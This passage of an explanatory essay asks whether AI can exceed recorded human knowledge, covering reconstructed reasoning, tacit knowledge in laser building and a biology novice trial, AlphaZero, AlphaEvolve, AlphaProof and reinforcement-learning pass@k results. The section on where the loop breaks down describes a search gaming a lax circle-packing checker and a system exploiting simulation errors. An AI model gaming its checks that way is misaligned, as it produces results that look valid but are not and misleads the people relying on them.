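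Researchers have tried to reconstruct the reasoning that written text leaves out and use it as training data. Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer train of thought. They had a stronger model write out the thinking that might have produced mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the pages and the added thoughts. It solved 25.4% of the problems on the MATH test, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the same amount of the original text alone.

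Part of that gain probably came from knowledge that the stronger model already had. Ruan and colleagues therefore also tested a version without one:

1. A small model suggests several trains of thought that could have led to a passage.
2. A scoring rule favours suggestions that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easier to predict.
3. The researchers train the model on the passage together with the thoughts they selected.
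4. The improved model suggests new thoughts, and the cycle repeats.

The model kept improving for at least three rounds. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang et al., also 2025) reports that adding generated explanations to the training text let models learn roughly three times as much from the same data.

Reconstructing the reasoning behind a text partly answers Rogers, who argued that models cannot invent the facts they need to learn. A reconstructed argument adds no observations, but it can show a learner why a conclusion follows from facts it already has. The reconstruction may be wrong about how the author thought. In mathematics this matters little if the steps are valid. In history or medicine, a convincing but false explanation could teach the model to reason badly, and an explanation can be false even if it makes the passage easier to predict.

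### What the remainder means for a jump

The amount of text that models have not yet trained on fits the catch-up argument fairly well. Developers may still find several times as much good text as the published training sets contain, but that increase would be much smaller than the growth in training data from early language models to today's. The remaining text is also harder to collect, and no one has shown that training on it would suddenly improve models in every field.

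Text that models have already trained on still has unused value, which is better evidence for the threshold reply. DeepSeek's larger model learned much more than its smaller one from almost the same text, and reconstructed reasoning made the same web pages several times more useful for learning mathematics. Swanson's link doesn't fit the catch-up argument, which divides knowledge into what is already recorded and ready to copy and what must still be slowly discovered. The facts behind the link were already in print, and only the connection between them was missing.

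However, if the threshold reply is right, models should also start to exploit this material abruptly and across many fields, and there is little sign of that so far. The clearest successes are in mathematics, where experts can check a proof without running an experiment. In medicine, if a model found thousands of links as good as Swanson's, people would still have to run thousands of trials, and most of the benefit would come only as those trials finished.

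## Knowledge that was never written down

A model that learned everything in every book would still lack some of the knowledge in human culture, because people know a great deal that they have never written down. If this unwritten part is large, models could learn everything in the written record and still be well below human experts at many kinds of work. Developers could then improve them a lot by collecting the unwritten knowledge.

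### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully put into words, so they can't pass it on through written instructions alone. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that we know more than we can tell. Native English speakers, for example, hear at once that "a red big car" is wrong, though few could state the rule.

Physical skills are usually tacit too, but they also depend on trained muscles and senses. A physicist who can explain how a bicycle stays upright still has to practise before she can ride one.

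Local knowledge of how a particular workplace runs is different, because people could easily write it down. An office manager may know that one supplier ignores emails but always answers the phone. She could explain this in a sentence, but nobody has asked her to.

Some knowledge is unwritten because nobody recorded it, and some because people can't put it into words. The two kinds pose different problems for AI developers. To learn what an office manager knows about her office, a model only needs access to her or her messages. To ride a bicycle, it would need a body and practice, or at least recordings of how riders move. But language models already put adjectives in the right order, even though few of their training texts explain the rule, because nearly all of those texts follow it. So a model can learn a skill that nobody can describe, provided that its training data contains enough of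 what skilled people produce.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science began in 1970, when the sociologist Harry Collins was looking for a topic for his master's thesis. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he wandered around his university's laboratories and ended up writing about a group trying to copy a new type of laser. Collins followed the laser through Britain and North America in *The TEA Set* (1974).

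A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced the TEA laser early in 1970. The laser used carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the width of the laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

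In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built it from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

The laboratories that succeeded in copying the laser had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with one that already had it working. Even then, their first attempts often failed, and they had to call or visit again. Another British group, which had entered the field too late for Collins's sample, built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't find out why, and they gave up.

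Personal contact supplied several things that the papers left out, including secrets. University laboratories saw one another as rivals, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A member of Origin said that an article should prove you have done something without enabling anyone else to do it. Only one British laboratory, a government defence establishment that Collins calls Grimbledon, helped most of the others freely, probably because it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from them. A Scottish department instead got its information from Americans who had taken their doctorates in the same research group as its own staff.

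Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. A scientist from Origin realized that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that builders then thought insignificant. He noticed only because he had built such lasers himself. The builders didn't fully understand the device, and one had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

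Visitors could also learn which difficulties were imaginary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the metalwork had to be very precise, and another laboratory found the shape impossible to make. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 on this problem.

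These cases show that a model trained only on the published papers would have missed much of what the builders needed. They are weaker evidence that no text could have supplied it. Once somebody knew that banister rail would do, they could pass it on in one sentence. Later articles were more detailed, and one included scale drawings and part numbers, although the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning the authors. Collins also says he chose this field because it was new and experimental, which suited his argument.

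In later work, Collins separated the reasons why some knowledge isn't written down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists tricks that scientists keep to themselves or journals have no room for, details that the expert doesn't think to mention and the newcomer doesn't think to ask about, and things that people have to see or feel. It also lists habits whose importance nobody has noticed, and abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people acquire by unconscious imitation.

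Scientists can overcome several of these obstacles. They may discover that a habit matters and write it down, or build a machine that makes the skill unnecessary. But this can take a long time, and Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, and the measurement still failed. It worked only after he came back the following summer. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present.

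Speaking grammatically is the hardest of Collins's cases to put into instructions, yet language models have learned it best. Whether a model can learn a skill therefore depends on whether the skill leaves enough traces in the training data, not on whether people can explain it. Speech and writing leave many traces, but somebody adjusting a laser may leave only a short article that omits the important parts.

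### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A good score on such a test doesn't show that a beginner with the same model could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly to find out whether AI could give untrained people skills they might misuse.

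Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five biology tasks. The researchers randomly chose 76 of them to have access to the internet, including YouTube, and gave the other 77 access to the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks.

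| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row compares four people with five, so it can't show whether the models helped. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial does rule out the very large effect that some people feared, at least for these models and beginners.

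Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimate that access to models makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to a large gain. People with models also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the internet-only group.

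Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that a video can show things that are hard to explain in text, such as what healthy cells look like. This fits the view that tacit knowledge limits language models.

The results for individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Models also seemed to help most with this task. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. For another task, participants needed exact information about the right materials, and the models' answers were frequently wrong. So part of the gap between written tests and laboratory results came from ordinary factual errors, which better models may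 stop making without learning anything tacit.

Some participants also made little use of the help they had, and 40% of those who had access to models never uploaded an image. But heavier users didn't do better at cell culture, so more practice with the models might not have changed much.

The trial is more than a year old. A member of the team, writing about it for METR, said that four new leading models appeared while it was running and that researchers should run such trials about twice a year. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

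The newer evidence comes mainly from written tests. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes questions about how scientists adapt published methods to work in their own laboratories. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, GPT-5.6 scored 47.1% and the open model Kimi K3 scored 45.7%. The accompanying paper, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), reports that models do fairly well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse on questions that depend on tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. This finding comes from an informal look at the failures, but it is what Collins's study would suggest, since the papers about the TEA laser also left out much of what builders needed to choose well.

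### What customer-support chats contain

Customer support provides the clearest case of a model picking up tacit skill. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support workers an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 5,000 workers and that their productivity rose by 15% on average. Beginners and less skilled workers gained the most.

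The best workers had never written a manual on how they calmed an angry customer or found the real problem. Their chats showed how they did it, and the assistant passed those habits on to colleagues who had never met them. For this kind of skill, a model can do part of what the visits to Origin and Grimbledon did for laser builders.

According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an earlier version of the study, the assistant gave no significant help to the most skilled and experienced workers. We would expect this from the catch-up argument, because the assistant helped other workers by bringing them closer to the level of the best.

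*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent study, reports a randomized experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Support workers with access to an AI assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings. The experiment confirms that such assistants can be useful, but faster chats alone don't show that anyone's tacit skill has spread, because the assistant may just have saved the workers some reading and typing.

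Models may also be able to put tacit skill into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers tried to reply as an expert teacher would. All of them saw the same three sample conversations. Some also received a model's explanation of the experts' tacit knowledge, others received the experts' own explanation, and a control group received neither. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. As the title indicates, the models' explanations worked better than the experts' own. This is plausible because an outsider who compares many examples can notice a habit that the expert takes for granted, but the experiment covered only one kind of skill.

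### Recording work as people do it

Developers can record what experts do instead of waiting for them to explain it. To train a robot, for example, a person can steer its arms through a task while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. A neural network then learns to predict the next movement from the images, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recording shows how the person moved but may leave out what they felt, such as how hard they were pressing.

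First-person video is easier to collect because people can wear a camera while doing their normal work. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), an article by a South Korean citizen journalist, describes LabOS, a system from researchers at Princeton and Stanford. They took an Alibaba model that can interpret images and trained it further on more than 240 first-person laboratory videos. A beginner wears glasses with a camera, and the system displays warnings when it detects a mistake.

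According to the article, one of the system's creators could not tell the results of complete beginners after one week from those of a researcher with ten years' experience. If true, this effect is far bigger than the one Hong and colleagues found. But the article doesn't give the number of beginners, and it mentions no group that worked without the glasses. The claim needs a trial like the one in 2025 before anyone relies on it.

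Employers can collect office work more cheaply still. Ekelhart and colleagues mention that Meta has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. They also show how a company can absorb expertise without any special recording:

1. An AI assistant drafts a reply to a customer in financial trouble, and a support worker replaces it with an approved exception to the usual rules.
2. The company's software saves both versions.
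3. A quality team reviews the correction and turns it into a model answer, which the assistant can look up when a similar case comes in.
4. Developers use the pair of replies as training data, so that the assistant learns to prefer the worker's version.
5. The next assistant inherits the improvement, even if the worker has left.

The worker's correction contains a fact about the company's rules and a decision about when an exception is fair, so this process can pick up local knowledge and judgement together. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) reports that leading Japanese companies have begun pilot projects to pass on workplace know-how in similar ways, but it doesn't establish how well the projects work.

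Experts can also turn what they know into tasks. For its test, Benchling worked with scientists who studied thousands of real experiments and identified the changes that had made a method work. Several experts reviewed these changes before they became questions. Benchling uses the questions to measure models, but developers could train models on similar ones. This captures knowledge that scientists use at the bench but rarely publish, although it misses anything the experts don't notice.

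### A limit or a second harvest

Unwritten knowledge may be a lasting limit on language models, or it may be a second source of human knowledge that developers will collect as they collected text. The support study is evidence for the second possibility in work that people do through a screen, because the conversations were enough to pass on part of the skill. That possibility is more doubtful for physical work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study of AI systems that operated a specialized microscope, in which a model's ability to answer questions about the subject did not reliably predict its ability to do the laboratory work.

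How quickly unwritten knowledge can be collected for training depends on how much of it has already been recorded. People had accumulated text long before any model could learn from it, but most physical skills exist only in living people and have to be recorded as those people work. If 10,000 people each wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, they would produce about 2.2 trillion tokens annually at Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 tokens per second of video. DeepSeek's text collection is about 15 times larger than that annual total.

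That comparison may be too pessimistic, because a model that already understands images and language could need far fewer examples to learn a new skill. LabOS used only a few hundred videos, and if its results hold up, developers may be able to add skills quickly without recording on a huge scale. Online video is also a kind of backlog, and the beginners in the trial found it more useful than any model. Such video shows what a demonstrator's hands do, but usually not how much force they apply.

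Office work looks more like a true overhang, since companies have kept years of messages, support chats and corrected drafts. But this material belongs to thousands of companies, and much of it concerns customers or trade secrets. Workers may also stop cooperating. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research in which people withhold knowledge when they expect others to use it against them, just as the British laser builders kept things from their rivals. These obstacles could make collecting the knowledge slow and uneven even where the data exists.

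Even if developers collect all this, the catch-up argument would still apply. Models would take longer to reach the limits of human culture than the written record suggests, but recordings of experts would mostly teach them what experts can already do. The delay also makes current progress harder to interpret, because a model that keeps improving after the good text has run out may be making new discoveries or may still be catching up with people.

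Collins goes further and locates an important kind of tacit knowledge in society as a whole, according to Taber's review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Individuals draw on this knowledge by taking part in social life, which lets them judge what a situation calls for. If he is right, recording people one at a time may miss it. Language models' fluency is evidence against the strictest version of this claim, because language is a social skill and the models learned it from records. But customs and workplaces keep changing, so a model with fixed weights will gradually become out of date.

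AI systems could also gather physical experience for themselves. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory robot system that saves lessons from its work and uses them later, without changing the underlying model's weights. Its developers have tested it on real laboratory tasks and in a simulated household. The system still relies on human-designed skills and safety rules, which may prevent it from adapting to unfamiliar operations and failures.

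Claims about such systems also need careful checking. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, is one of the best-known examples. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, its developers published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about which materials were new and which attempts had succeeded. If robots do learn reliably from their own experiments, that knowledge won't come from human culture. It could become a new overhang, and it could include skills that no person has ever had.

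## Self-play and automated search where results can be checked

In a few fields, AI systems discover things that no human taught them. They make huge numbers of attempts, a checker scores each one, and the best become the starting point for further attempts. Some of these systems never copied anything from people, so they help test the catch-up argument, which predicts slow progress once there is nothing left to copy.

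### How AlphaZero learned

Nobody managed to write down rules of thumb that made a computer play Go well, so programs had to learn the game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended this method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no examples of human play. Training went as follows:

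1. The network starts with random weights. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried.
3. The share of the search that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at the opponent's replies.
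4. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
5. Gradient descent shifts the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network then plays the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces this quantity:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ

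Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move *a*, *p*ₐ is the network's probability and *π*ₐ is the search's. The second term is the same kind of error that pretraining reduces, but a language model in pretraining learns to match human authors, while AlphaZero's network learns to match its own search. Suppose the network gives an odd-looking move a probability of 5%, but the search devotes 60% of its effort to it. Training raises the 5% towards 60%, so in similar positions the network suggests the move immediately and the search can look further ahead.

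AlphaZero then played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against a strong earlier program for that game. The Go opponent had trained for only three days, far less than DeepMind's strongest Go programs.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

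AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training at chess, and after eight hours at Go it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate training games, so four hours of training took more than two years of chip time. It beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, 80,000 a second compared with 70 million. It also found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself.

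Human examples don't seem to have been an advantage in the long run. In 2017, AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 a few months later.

In Go, then, discovery was not much slower than copying, contrary to what the catch-up argument assumes. Because the program never copied people, there was no reason for its progress to slow when it reached their level. But although Silver and colleagues used the same general method for each game, they trained a separate network for each one, so nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with Go.

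### What Go players learned

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the sudden improvement in professional Go after AlphaGo, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated how much the player's choice lowered the chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. A move that lowered it by two percentage points scored 98.

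After the new programs arrived, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Novel moves, meaning the first in each game to create a sequence nobody had played before, improved by about 1.1. Novel moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a second research team's study of nearly 750,000 moves, which found a larger overall effect. According to *Computers and chess masters*, that study found that the quality of play rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained the most.

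Players did more than memorize the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves after the 20th also improved, although by then 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game.

Access to the programs seems to have mattered more than AlphaGo's fame. Korean players serving in the army without access did not improve significantly, while their peers did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing the reasoning behind an AI's moves helps, but that seeing the moves alone may not help much. Similarly, Collins found that people building lasers needed more than a description of the finished device.

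AI changed Go as a whole less than these results might suggest. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. Human players had changed openings much more in the early 20th century. This is compatible with the earlier results, because people can keep their usual first moves and still play better afterwards. But at least in openings, AI's contribution looks more like an improvement to an existing tradition than the start of a new one.

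Beheim also thinks Farrell's description of AI as a social technology probably fits the 2016 AlphaGo, which learned from human games, better than it fits the programs that taught themselves. With those programs, knowledge flowed from machines to people.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new chess ideas directly from the network:

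1. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger throughout the preferred one. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether it improved on others. This stage of filtering removed 97.6% of the candidates.
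3. They dropped another 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the answers and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

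In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. Chess players already knew both techniques, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

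The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero is more informative about a fresh overhang. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the earlier version played positions of that type as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Once one system had made the discovery, another could learn it with far less training. Culture gave humans the same advantage, though here it covered only a narrow set of chess positions.

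### Evolving programs

Most problems, unlike chess, have no fixed list of legal moves, but if a solution can be written as a program, a language model can propose changes to it and a computer can run the result. An early success was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024. It was applied to the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a grid without any three forming a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that produced one with 512.

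Its successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare its method to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied it to encryption software for Google's AI chips, also describes the main steps:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution.
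2. The system picks some of the better programs from its archive and asks a language model to change them.
3. It runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best go into the archive, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

One result concerned multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method reduces this to 49. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's improvement for matrices of complex numbers among its main results. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 multiplications, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas. The method can be repeated on larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of numbers. For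 a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, six repetitions would save about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method, since (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88.

Georgiev and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It matched the best known constructions for most of them and improved on several. This fits the catch-up argument fairly well, since the system matched human results more often than it beat them. But some of the known constructions may already be the best possible, and the language model may have learned some of them from its training text.

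Other researchers can now build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine tests. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's practical uses, so some of its discoveries can make AI development cheaper. General language models have since solved open mathematical problems too, often without a purpose-built archive and evaluator.

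### A proof assistant as the referee

Many mathematical questions need a proof, not just a better construction. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for these questions. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a relative of AlphaZero. In AlphaProof, a position is an unfinished proof, and a move is a step written in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The network suggests steps and estimates how many more are needed, a search explores them, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

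AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Mathematics has no standard opening position from which a program can reach every theorem by playing, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the meaning of the problem, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the altered statement.

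For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated easier or more general variants and trained on those before returning to the originals. The table shows how much extra computing time helped on problems it had not trained on. The times are for a single chip.

| Average computing time per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam (university contest) problems solved |
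|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the top row to the bottom, computing time rises by a factor of 360,000, while the success rate doesn't quite double on the Olympiad problems and roughly doubles on the Putnam ones. With a perfect checker, more computing still helped, but each gain took far more of it than the last.

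At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematicians also invent new concepts and judge which are interesting. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting, so AlphaProof would need something like Byrnes's discernment to judge that.

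### Where the loop breaks down

Outside mathematics and software, there is often no checker, and where one exists, it may measure the wrong thing. Suppose an evaluator scores programs for packing circles into a square and ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit, to allow for rounding. A strong search may find packings that beat the record only because every circle overlaps its neighbours slightly. The better the search, the more likely it is to find such a loophole. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months improving the checker by working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

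Physical experiments are a reliable way to check results, but they are slow. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. If each position needed a week-long laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratory benches running all year would take about 55,000 years. A system that learned more from each result would need far fewer experiments, and simulations could replace some of them. But simulations can be wrong, and a system might learn to exploit their errors.

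Even a fast, exact checker is useless for training if no attempt passes. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because every game ends in a result, even a badly played one, but random text almost never proves a theorem. If a proof takes ten steps, and only one of 1,000 possible choices works at each step, blind guessing would succeed once in 10³⁰ attempts. A network that has learned enough from human proofs to choose correctly half the time at each step would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and training on the proofs that pass the checker could then start to improve it.

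### How much people still supply

AlphaZero depended the least on people, who supplied the rules of chess and the learning method. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof also found some results that went beyond the human record, but their language models needed human text before they could make useful attempts. Rogers is therefore right that human knowledge can remain important to a general method, but the results can still go beyond what people knew.

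Go programs moved from human games to self-play in less than two years. Mathematics may not follow the same path, because a mathematical system needs a steady supply of worthwhile problems, while a Go program needs only one starting position. AlphaProof takes a small step towards supplying its own problems by generating variants of one that somebody has already chosen.

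## Whether trained language models now go beyond what humans have recorded

AlphaZero and AlphaProof each relied on a search procedure designed for one kind of problem. Developers now also use checkers to train general language models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers disagree about what this training achieves. It may teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may only make the model more reliable at what it had already learned from human text, which researchers call "sharpening". If sharpening is all that happens, the range of problems a model can solve still depends on what it learned from people, as we would expect from the catch-up argument.

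### Many attempts at the same problem

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has two problems. The base model, which has only been pretrained, solves the first in 5% of its attempts and the second in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 60% of its attempts but never solves the second. The table shows the average pass@k over the two problems.

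| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. But training has left it unable to solve the second problem, and this loss is visible only when *k*, the number of answers sampled, is large.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.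 Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results. Yue, Chen and colleagues also did a training run of their own, which raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

A model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest grade-school word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, it wrote at least one solution with sound reasoning, so luck explains little of its success. The base model also assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the answers it tended to write itself, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

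Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, extended what the model could do, unlike practice alone. The distilled model clearly outperformed its base model even at large *k*. These results are good evidence for the catch-up argument, at least for the small models and short training runs of early 2025. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

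### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can gain new abilities without its overall score rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. As ordinary training went on, the model became able to solve a noticeable share of them, but it also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

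The losses may be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and reports that most of the method's advantage comes from preserving this ability. The ability matters in practice because a user who has a way to check answers can run a model many times and keep an attempt that works.

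A harder difficulty is that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a planned sequence of problems (a curriculum) can take a model beyond its base version. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why practice on problems a model can solve could help with those it can't. If a model gets each step of a 40-step solution right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 95% per step, about one attempt in eight will succeed. The model can now solve a problem that was out of reach, even though no single step is new to it. Whether to call this sharpening or a new ability is mostly a question of definition.

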